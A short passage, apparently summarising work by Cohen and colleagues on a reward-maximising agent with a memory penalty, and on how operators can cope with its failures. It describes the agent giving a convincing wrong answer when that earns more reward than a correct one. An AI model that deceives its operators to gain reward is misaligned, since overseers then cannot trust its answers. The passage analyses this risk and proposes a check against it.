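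The penalty on memory doesn't make the agent search less. Within an episode, it still looks for the plan with the highest reward. If a convincing wrong answer gets more reward than a correct one, the agent has a reason to give the wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues consider this a failure that operators can survive and learn from. They suggest asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument that its earlier proposal will fail.
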